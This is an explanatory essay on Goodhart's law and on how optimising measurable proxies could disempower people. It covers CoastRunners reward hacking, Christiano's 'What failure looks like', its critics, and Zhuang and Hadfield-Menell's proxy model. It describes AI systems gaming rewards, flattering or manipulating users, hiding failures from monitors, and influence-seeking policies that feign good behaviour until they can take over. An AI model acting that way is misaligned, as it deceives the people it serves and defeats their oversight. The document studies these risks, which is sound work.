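# How optimising the wrong measure of value could disempower people without hostile AI

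## Goodhart's law, proxies and what counts as disempowerment

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who included the idea in a footnote on monetary policy in 1975. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken it up because some of them worry that an AI system, or a society that relies on many of them, could erode what people value by pursuing a measurable proxy for it too well. People could eventually lose much of their say over the future even though nothing had set out to take it from them.

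### The money targets behind the law

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. One of his early assignments was to find out whether national income and interest rates could predict the amount of money that people and firms hold. By 1970 the Bank had estimates of this relation that looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank used the result as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the £M3 relation had broken down. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the newly freed banks, which competed so fiercely for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan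 and depositing the money straight back.

Similar relations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the one that broke down worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. In Britain, the relation for M1, which was not the preferred indicator, continued to hold. Goodhart turned the pattern into a joke for a conference in Australia, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

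The Thatcher government, elected in 1979, put a target for £M3 at the centre of its economic strategy despite warnings from the Bank. When officials lifted a last control on deposits in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and colleagues expected £M3 to rise by a little over 2 per cent in a month, but it rose by nearly 5. In an October 1986 lecture, printed as the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the Bank's Governor conceded that Britain had hit only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after ministers had raised the range. Inflation, meanwhile, had fallen from a peak of over 20 per cent to about 3. The government dropped its explicit target for broad money in the Budget speech of March 1987, printed in Hansard (1987), the record of parliamentary debates. The Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework* (1997) describes how Britain then targeted the exchange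 rate for a time, and later inflation itself.

This episode was milder than the law's reputation suggests. £M3 stopped tracking inflation, but inflation still fell at about the pace the government wanted, which Goodhart attributes to high interest rates, an expensive pound and a growing willingness to confront the unions. Seven years was a long time to keep a faulty measure, but ministers had the inflation figures, and anyone could check £M3 against them.

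A measure can fail under Goodhart's law even when the original correlation was real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Sales of rings might well predict births a year or so later, but if a government rationed rings to slow population growth, couples would marry without them and have children without marrying. Steele also explains a closely related critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that relations estimated under one policy cannot predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a harsher warning, also in the 1970s, that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

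The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from Strathern (1997). *'Improving ratings'* is an anthropological critique of audit in British universities, and its wording reworks a line by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart as everyone comes to expect one. This version is broader than Goodhart's because it is not specific to governments or money, so computer scientists could adopt it.

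### Goal, proxy and pressure in a boat race

The best-known AI example comes from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to play it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns more of a number called the reward. Most people who play CoastRunners understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing, and used it as the reward.

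The trained agent never finished the race. It steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The *goal* is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. In CoastRunners, it was to race well. The *proxy* is the measure or objective that a process optimises in place of the goal, here the score. *Misspecification* is any difference between the two, whether by omission, coarseness or error. In CoastRunners it was an omission, since finishing the race earned nothing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as choosing a high-scoring option from a space of options.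 *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the process searches for such an option.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write G(s) for the value of a state s according to the true goal and M(s) for its value according to the proxy. They imagine a regulator who cannot see G and so permits only states where M(s) ≥ c, for some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure.

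Let s be one way of driving the boat. At a low threshold c, many ordinary races qualify. Raising c a little excludes boats that dawdle or miss the course, so the racing probably improves. But OpenAI reports that circling the lagoon scores more than any normally completed race can. Once c exceeds the best score possible in a normal race, every ordinary race is excluded and only circling the lagoon remains. The proxy was equally misspecified throughout, but the optimisation pressure increased. Optimising a proxy beyond the point at which the goal stops improving is called *overoptimisation*.

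Researchers call the agent's behaviour *specification gaming*, which means scoring high on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. When the objective is a training reward, the usual term is *reward hacking*. Both names suggest cheating, which is misleading here. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, a series of small rewards meant to make a task easier to learn, and explains that they changed which strategy was best. The agent was right to circle given the reward it had, and a more capable agent would have circled more effectively.

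That boat was not hostile to the people who trained it, and they could see the fire and the collisions on the screen. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this behaviour. That is plausible, but it depends on the fact that anyone can tell at a glance whether a boat is racing.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The lagoon is one kind of failure among several. Manheim and Garrabrant sort them into four mechanisms, which often occur together but work differently.

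In the **regressional** case, M = G + noise in the notation above, so selecting for a high M also selects for noise. Suppose a firm hires by a test whose scores are ability plus luck. The people with the highest scores will tend to be both able and lucky. If ability and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, candidates who score 30 points above average will on average be only 15 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because with noise of this kind a stricter cut-off still finds abler people, though not as able as their scores suggest.

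In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, a relation can hold over the range where people have observed it but fail outside that range. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of air. A surveyor who learns the correct rule from low masts and uses it to find the windiest height will search past the point where the rule stops applying. A cruder version of the problem arises when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and relies on it beyond that stretch. The boat race seems to be an extremal case, since points and progress do go together for boats that are racing, and only the search for extreme scores led away from racing.

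**Causal** failures occur when intervening breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A planner with an accurate map of wind speeds builds windmills in the windiest places, but enough windmills will slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this failure doesn't require ignorance, since the map was accurate until the planner acted on it. The simplest example is a teacher who improves a class's results by altering the marks, which raises the measure without improving learning. Goodhart's own relation probably failed partly for this reason, because the Bank removed the lending limits under which banks had produced all the earlier figures.

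The last mechanism, **adversarial** Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. In a story from colonial India that may well be legend, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. In a subtler form, which involves no reward, an agent knows which measure the regulator will select on and acts beforehand so that the selection serves the agent's goals.

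Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party. The others need only someone optimising a measure that is simpler than the world. Even the second party need not be hostile, since the cobra breeders had nothing against the authorities and just wanted the money. We can therefore argue from Goodhart's law about AI without assuming ill will, but we still have to explain how a failed proxy could cause people to lose power, which requires a definition of power.

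### What it means to lose power

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that matter to them. People can lose something they value without being disempowered. If a town's only good bakery closes, its residents are worse off, but they may still have a say in what replaces it. If they have no way left to affect what opens there, they are disempowered, even if the new shop is excellent.

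In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, especially those involved in building a good life. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. Power-over can be harmless. A basketball coach has a great deal of it, but a team that consents to the coaching and benefits from it has not been disempowered. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*, and someone always loses from it. In contrast, one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and so can do more, and the patients can do more as well.

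Two further kinds of disempowerment in Bales's scheme matter more for proxies, because people can suffer them without anyone giving orders. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a meaningful life. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss, by humanity as a whole, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so that neither democratic votes nor a dictator's whims could steer it. Bales does not assume that every loss of power is bad, and distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society from a democracy losing it.

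Bales's paper is mostly about takeover, in which AI systems seize power. In two footnotes, Bales allows for another route, in which many systems with narrow goals together incapacitate or disenfranchise humans, though none of them aimed to. Bales sets this possibility aside because it would need its own paper. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues defend a version of it in work quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In their version, humans gradually lose influence without any coordinated bid for power by AI.

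### Where hostility begins

Hostile AI here means an AI system that seeks to harm, deceive or overpower people as a strategy of its own. The boat clearly wasn't hostile in this sense, but it still did damage, ramming its rivals because collisions lost it too few points to matter. Optimising a proxy can likewise damage anything people care about that the proxy leaves out.

A system that seeks power for itself also clearly counts as hostile AI. Bales, following earlier writers, takes power to be whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. If that is right, a capable system might have reason to gather money or control whatever its goal is, though this depends largely on the goal's scope. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on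 when or how. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a larger system with a part devoted only to making money, which might propose plans that destroy the world in order to make more. A badly chosen proxy can therefore produce hostile AI too. The claim that people could be disempowered without hostile AI does not cover such cases, even if the proxy was chosen innocently.

A system that manipulates people because manipulation scores well falls between indifference and power-seeking. If the reward is human approval, training may strengthen flattery or confident falsehoods for the same reason that it strengthened circling in the lagoon. Bales observes that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is one way to exercise power, and that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly this way. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues.

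It is disputed whether such manipulation counts as disempowerment "without hostile AI". One can reasonably describe it as ordinary specification gaming in which the system exploits a person instead of a game's targets. One can also reply that the system deceives people, as hostile systems do. The disagreement is over whether the system has an aim of its own. It may mislead people only because training rewarded the habit, or it may do so to serve a further aim that it would pursue even where misleading them earned no reward. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In both cases, the person being influenced is often the one who would have to notice that the proxy had gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers could see that the boat was on fire, but a flattered user thinks the system is serving them well.

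## The argument from measurable goals to lost human influence

The worry that people could lose their influence because of a badly chosen proxy has an older and a newer version. In the older one, a single very powerful machine pursues a badly stated objective literally, and nobody can stop it. In the newer one, many useful systems each pursue something measurable, and people gradually lose influence while most of the measurements look good. The older version is better known, but it usually ends with a machine that works against people, so the newer one is much closer to disempowerment without hostile AI.

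### One machine and a badly stated wish

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), gave an early warning in 1960. He argued that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later compared the problem to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that his food did too. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the name to a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI system.

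In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined machines that satisfy only the literal wording of a goal. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might fix their faces in a permanent grin. It might understand that nobody wanted this, but its objective is based on smiles, just as the reward in CoastRunners was based on points.

In Ovid's telling, the god relents and lets Midas wash off his gift in a river. The argument about machines assumes that people get no such second chance, partly because the machine is so capable and partly because it would have a reason to stop them from changing its objective. A machine built to maximise smiles, for example, would predict fewer smiles if people gave it a different objective.

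Recent statements of the fast version mainly emphasise capability. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. They argue that an AI system better than humans at everything is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods is human extinction. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports a similar warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them. Hinton thinks that even with no bad actor involved, a system might derive subgoals that cause it "to want to get rid of people".

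A machine that aims to get rid of people is hostile AI. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, gives a similar picture of Bostrom's argument, in which the machine pursues its own aims by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. In that scenario, the bad proxy only starts the conflict between people and the machine, and the conflict decides the outcome.

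### Why trial and error favours what people can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that AI failure would look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. His post on the online forum LessWrong, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), offers a two-part story instead. Part I, "You get what you measure", assumes that AI spreads through the economy fairly gradually and that people fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments under the post, however, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

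Christiano's argument starts with someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. They can try many ways of persuading people like Bob and keep whichever works, or they can build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for the action that leads him to vote for Alice. They don't need to know why the chosen message works. Christiano argues that these methods are powerful for any goal that someone can easily measure over a short period.

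Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether it would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is not much help because the results take years to arrive, Bob cannot live through both outcomes and compare them, and he may lack the understanding he needs to judge which was better. Data still matter for such tasks, but Christiano argues that people have to understand what they are doing, and why it should turn out well, before they can learn from the data.

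Campaign managers knew this long before computers. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a huge number of possible strategies and actions. This increases optimisation pressure, mainly towards goals that can be scored.

People may also have less and less choice about relying on scores. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains that the less people understand a system's decisions, the more sense it makes to do what the system suggests and see what happens. Someone breeding an organism judges it the same way, by how well it does rather than how it makes its decisions. So as AI systems take on work that few people can follow, their makers will increasingly train them on measured outcomes.

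Christiano lists five pairs of goals, each with one goal that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. The right-hand column below adds an example of how someone could achieve the easily measured goal without the other.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure | How the two could come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading me | Helping me find out what is true | A confident falsehood persuades better than a hedged truth |
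| Reducing my feeling of uncertainty | Increasing my knowledge of the world | A wrong answer settles the question |
| Improving my reported life satisfaction | Helping me live a good life | I come to expect less |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime | Victims give up on reporting it |
| Increasing my wealth on paper | Increasing my effective control over resources | I own shares in a company that I cannot influence |

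Persuasion, certainty, satisfaction and reported crime all depend on what someone believes or is willing to say. Strong optimisation can therefore raise these scores by changing what people believe or say, without changing anything else in the world. Wealth on paper can mislead in a different way. People could get steadily richer by every published measure and still be able to do less with their money. This bears directly on disempowerment, which includes losing the ability to command resources.

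### Four institutions that drift

Christiano then applies the pattern to institutions. He predicts that people will try to use these new powers by building proxies for what they care about, and that the proxies will diverge from those goals over time.

Christiano's first example is corporations, where profit is the proxy for value to consumers. Profit is a tolerable proxy when customers can judge what they are buying and the law rules out the worst ways of making money. But Christiano expects that, with enough optimisation, profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

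The case of investors is probably the most surprising of the four, because they lose influence even though they own shares in these ever more profitable corporations. Some of them will try to use the profits to affect the world, but they will depend on advisers to tell them what their money achieved. An adviser who convinces a client that a donation changed something does as well as one who made sure that it did. Christiano suggests that investors will eventually be surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

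In law enforcement, the proxies are fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security. Good policing improves both measures, but so do hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing or manipulating citizens. Legislation may come to be about *seeming* to address real problems. Christiano expects lawmakers to eventually do this by undermining people's ability to perceive problems and by telling increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going.

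These cases are more harmful in combination because each group is supposed to correct another's failures. Police and regulators are supposed to stop companies from stealing, legislators are supposed to oversee the police, and voters are supposed to replace bad legislators. If all of these checks rely on proxies that have drifted from the goals they stand for, one group is less likely to correct another's failure.

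However, the cases are stories rather than evidence. Each uses the word "eventually" without giving a date, and describes few of the steps in between. Even a reader who found the post compelling conceded in the comments that it was light on concrete details. It is easy to believe that companies will use AI to sell people things they don't need, but the post doesn't show how this would lead to most profit coming from extortion and theft, which is a much bigger claim.

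### Why repairs might fail without an alarm

Christiano expects people to fix their proxies for a while by recognising problems, improving the measures and imposing ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. The problem arises when the whole system grows too complex for human reasoning to repair directly, because repairing it then requires trial and error, which itself needs a measure of success.

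In a hypothetical city, the council discovers that the police department has been discouraging complaints, so it adds an anonymous survey of how safe residents feel. The department learns to raise the survey score with visible patrols in the days before the survey, so the council decides to buy an AI auditing system to catch such tricks. Several are for sale, and the council can't check their findings in detail, which is why it wanted one. It picks the system whose past clients had the fewest scandals. But a client may have few scandals because its police behave well or because nobody finds out when they behave badly. The council has replaced a proxy for safety with a proxy for good auditing, and it is now less able to notice if the new proxy fails too.

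Christiano adds that large-scale attempts at reform will eventually run into the combined optimisation of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. The systems need not conspire, since each can find a way round a reform that lowers its own score. Critics have replied that the effects of millions of systems with different goals should mostly cancel out. That seems right for most policies, but less so for reforms that would limit all the systems at once, such as a ban on optimising for a whole class of measures.

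Penalties might not fix the problem either. In the later talk, Christiano describes a system that gets a low reward from a human after breaking a server. The penalty might teach the system not to break servers, or to make sure that nobody flags the breakage. Both policies avoid the low reward, and Christiano finds it very unclear which one training would produce. But he also points out that AI systems monitoring other AI systems are not bad in themselves, since they appear in hopeful stories about the future too.

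In Part I, Christiano argues that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many ordinary people will have a vague sense that something is off and may push for reforms, but the reforms will be badly aimed. A country that substantially slows AI down will fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people will have good reasons to disagree about whether there is a problem, because people really will be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control from them will resemble familiar ones such as corporate lobbying. Christiano also accepts that there may be legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' implicit purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

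There would also be no atrocities to settle whether things had gone wrong. In the comments, Christiano suggests that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Those videos will still look fine when this world goes wrong.

When £M3 failed, British ministers could still check it against the inflation figures. In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", the other figures are also proxies that something is optimising. Human discussion about the future, which now does a lot to steer society, becomes weak compared with reasoning improved by trial and error, until people "ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

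Part I is hard to test because it describes a society that looks rich and contented, which we would also expect to see if AI went well. The case for it therefore depends on evidence about its intermediate steps. Although Part I is called slow, Christiano later granted in the comments that this stage could look pretty brief to an onlooker.

### Systems that seek influence

Part II of the post describes a different failure. Training tries out a vast number of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence for its own sake. One that understood its situation would also score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence while it has little. The trainers could not distinguish it from a policy that simply does its job by looking at the score alone.

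Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. One reason for concern is that many different goals lead to seeking influence, while few match what people intended. But training modifies policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. On balance, Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

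The ending is also more violent. Influence-seeking systems behave usefully until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, some of them stop cooperating and the failures cascade. Earlier, small failures might have served as a warning, but Christiano notes that if people deal with those promptly, there may never be a medium-sized failure that provokes a serious response.

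In Part I of *What failure looks like*, the systems pursue the proxies that people gave them, and people lose influence because the proxies were wrong. The systems in Part II only appear to pursue their proxies, so they are hostile AI in the sense used here. The CoastRunners boat belongs with Part I. A commenter on the post pointed out that an agent seeking influence might have finished the race properly to win its designers' trust, whereas this one openly circled a lagoon. The boat is weak evidence about more capable systems, though, because a program trained only on a boat race has little information about its designers.

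The two parts also overlap. Christiano sees no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing its proxy. An automated company that takes its investors' money and disappears could be an example of either. Part I could turn into Part II if influence-seeking systems took hold in a world that people could no longer steer.

### The argument in five steps

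Christiano does not number the steps of Part I, but there are five, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *People's goals reach AI systems and institutions as proxies.* Training objectives, sales targets and performance indicators all support this step if they leave out things that the people concerned care about. It would be in trouble if developers could get AI systems to act on what people mean, without relying on any measure that stands in for it.

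2. *Strong optimisation separates the proxy from the goal.* The best support would come from cases in which somebody measured the goal independently while optimisation of the proxy increased, and saw the two part company. Cases in which very hard optimisation left them moving together would count against it.

3. *Past some point, optimisation lowers the goal instead of merely failing to raise it.* This is a stronger claim than step 2. With a noisy hiring test, for instance, the proxy separates from the goal without doing harm. Step 3 needs cases in which the goal rises and then falls. If gains usually just shrink towards nothing, the argument describes waste and not damage.

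4. *People do not correct the proxy in time.* What matters here is how fast people notice and repair a bad proxy compared with how fast the damage grows. A measure that survived for years after people knew it was harmful would support the step, and so would a repair that went wrong in the same way as the original. A record of quick and lasting repairs would undermine it, especially in cases where the harm was hard to see.

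5. *The loss extends to people's power to steer society.* Evidence of harm is not enough for this, however bad the harm is. It has to be harm that leaves people less able to command resources, influence decisions or reverse what has happened. Cases in which a bad proxy did great damage, and people then threw it out and recovered, tell against step 5 even though they support step 3.

The conclusion requires all five steps to hold. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. The evidence is also likely to be uneven, because researchers can test in a laboratory whether a proxy diverges from a goal, but not whether a civilisation loses control of its future.

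### Early objections and replies

In December 2019 the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky published *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which raises three objections to Part I but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

The first is historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to problems in which every relation is linear. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. Its recommendations included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again, and the computer prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky thinks this is how people usually treat a new method. They apply it as widely as they can, notice where it fails to solve the problem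 they actually have, and stop. People did not forget about love, honour or justice in the age of computers, even though no algorithm could calculate them.

This is a good objection to step 4, the claim that people fail to correct proxies in time. One commenter replied that Part I only applies once AI accounts for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that this has no real precedent. Another pointed out that the early algorithms only gave advice. Dantzig could reject the vinegar, whereas a system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone has checked its decisions. Anyone can also see without expert help that 500 gallons of vinegar is not a sensible meal, so the example tells us little about proxies that fail in ways people cannot see.

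Grue_Slinky next objected that there was no evidence of the slow failure. If it builds up gradually, it should be visible well before AI matches human abilities, and companies were already using a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s. A commenter replied that AI's economic effect was still very minor, and that the disputes over biased algorithms were arguably an early sign, since nobody can measure a classifier's fairness. Another commenter pointed to social media.

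The objection was fair in 2019 but is weaker now, at least for the early steps. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current systems as pursuing something like *apparent* task success, driven mostly by a jumble of motivations that did well in training. It finds no coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage. If that description is right, current systems have roughly the fault that Part I predicts, because looking successful is much easier to measure than being successful. The description still includes no case of anyone losing control over society.

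The remaining objection is that measurability is only one of several things that limit machine learning. Machine learning also does better with huge datasets. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures for it, so AI might advance microeconomics much faster than macroeconomics. Machine learning is also relatively weak at working out causes. Grue_Slinky suspects that one could write an alarming story about any of these limitations. The reply was that AI will probably outgrow the others, and that difficulty doing what people mean instead of what they measure is the limitation most likely to remain. I find this a fairly convincing reason to worry about measurability more than the rest, since more data and better causal reasoning help a system pursue its objective without improving the objective itself. But it falls well short of showing that the limitation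 will last.

The replies also showed that readers disagreed about what Part I predicts. One commenter pictured a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. The commenter had described this to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared the picture. They thought Part I described a world that is worse than ours from moment to moment. Christiano has written elsewhere that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem is their share of influence over the future. On that reading, people could be disempowered without being poor or unhappy, which makes step 5 more important and evidence about present harm less important.

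According to a later objection, a police department's AI system would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and court cases to suppress complaints for years without anyone finding out. That seems to take general reasoning about as good as a person's. But a system that can reason that well should also be able to follow a vague instruction such as "keep people safe and don't deceive them", so nobody would need to give it a crude target. If it understood the instruction and worked against it anyway, Part I would become the more familiar story of a hostile AI.

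The dilemma is serious, but I don't think it refutes Part I. Some of the harm requires no planning. A department that tested a thousand versions of its complaint form and kept whichever produced the fewest complaints would be suppressing complaints without planning to or knowing anything about journalists. And a system that can follow a vague instruction may still have learned to do what its judges rated highly, if its makers had only ratings to train it on.

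Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about Part I for a different reason. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problem by default. The story seemed to Shah to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, but people could use more capable AI systems to reason better, much as they have used paper and the internet. Shah noted that Christiano had been promoting this approach. Shah considered influence-seeking systems a much harder problem.

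If Shah is right, the ability to correct proxies could grow along with the pressure on them, and step 4 would fail. This is most plausible where people can check an answer they could not have found themselves, as they often can with a mathematical proof. It is less clear for a question like Bob's, because his rating is easy to collect but might be the same for an assistant that helped him think about Alice and one that merely left him feeling well informed.

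## Models in which the objective leaves something out

The CoastRunners boat shows that optimising a proxy can defeat the goal, but one case is weak evidence of how often to expect this. We can at least use a mathematical model to work out what has to be true for it to happen. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the best-known model of proxies that leave out some of the things people value, as the game's score left out finishing the race.

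### A partial proxy and a limited budget

In the model, what a person wants depends on L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A state s lists the amount of every attribute, and its utility U(s) is how good it is for that person. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Keeping an attribute high therefore always takes some resources. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ.

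The person can change the world only through a machine, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the robot. The person can tell it about only J of the attributes, where J < L, perhaps because the others are too hard to measure. The robot receives a proxy utility function Ũ that depends on the named attributes alone. It then changes the world little by little, always through feasible states, until Ũ is as high as it can go. Lowering the unnamed attributes helps the robot only by freeing resources that it can use for the named ones.

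By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a final state z, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out has fallen to its minimum (zₖ = bₖ). If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This does not yet establish harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may be optimal, since the named attributes could be worth everything the robot gave up for them.

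### A recommender with four attributes

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers put those two in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

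Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result without giving starting amounts. Suppose the system starts at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), with a chronological feed that is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose also that it raises the two named attributes together and lowers the other two by equal amounts.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
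| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade raises utility. Moving from the first row to the second adds 2 to the proxy and takes only about 1.1 from diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal, and after that the same kind of trade becomes steadily worse. In the last step the system gives up 2 units of diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1, and gives no sign of when utility starts to fall.

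This is the rise and fall that step 3 of the argument requires. Measuring more attributes would help, but a proxy that included three of the four would end with about 5.8 of each of those three and a utility of 17.3, which is still worse than keeping the chronological feed.

### How far the unnamed attributes can fall

Utility in this example never drops below 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no attention for ad revenue. Squaring makes a negative amount use as much attention as a positive one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is about losses that have no limit.

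Optimisation is *u-costly* if it eventually leaves the person with a utility of at most u. Theorem 2 states that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u. The second is that for every u, every proxy based on fewer than L attributes and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a level B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B. So when these sets are compact, optimisation will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level or lower, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

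*Compact* means, roughly, that nobody can keep pushing the world in one direction without either running out of resources or letting utility fall below u. This tends to hold when each further unit of resource used on an attribute adds less utility than the last. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where it fails. Two attributes x and y satisfy x + y ≤ 5, and utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as the unit of x did, so trading x for y raises utility without limit and a proxy that includes only y does no harm.

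Another of Neth's examples shows why the lower bound matters. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. If y cannot go below 0, the robot ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If y can fall to −10, the robot ends at about x = 4.32 and y = −10. It gives up ten more units of y to gain 0.07 of x, and utility falls to about −5.7. Reducing y always allows slightly more x, so lowering the bound always makes the result worse. For a real recommender, diversity has an obvious lower bound, since no feed is less varied than one video on repeat, but the lower bound on a community's well-being is much less clear.

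Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition to rely on. It is too weak because it can hold even when the person gains from a badly incomplete proxy. If the robot in the last example starts at (2, 2) and y cannot go below 0, the condition holds, but utility rises from 4 to 4.25. It is also too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

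Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance* instead. It holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that fully optimising the proxy leaves utility lower than it started. The chronological feed meets the condition, because it began with a utility of 18.8 and the best possible feed with no diversity has a utility of 17.3. A feed that began at (3, 3, 4, 4), with a utility of 14, would not meet it, and optimising the proxy would raise that feed's utility very slightly.

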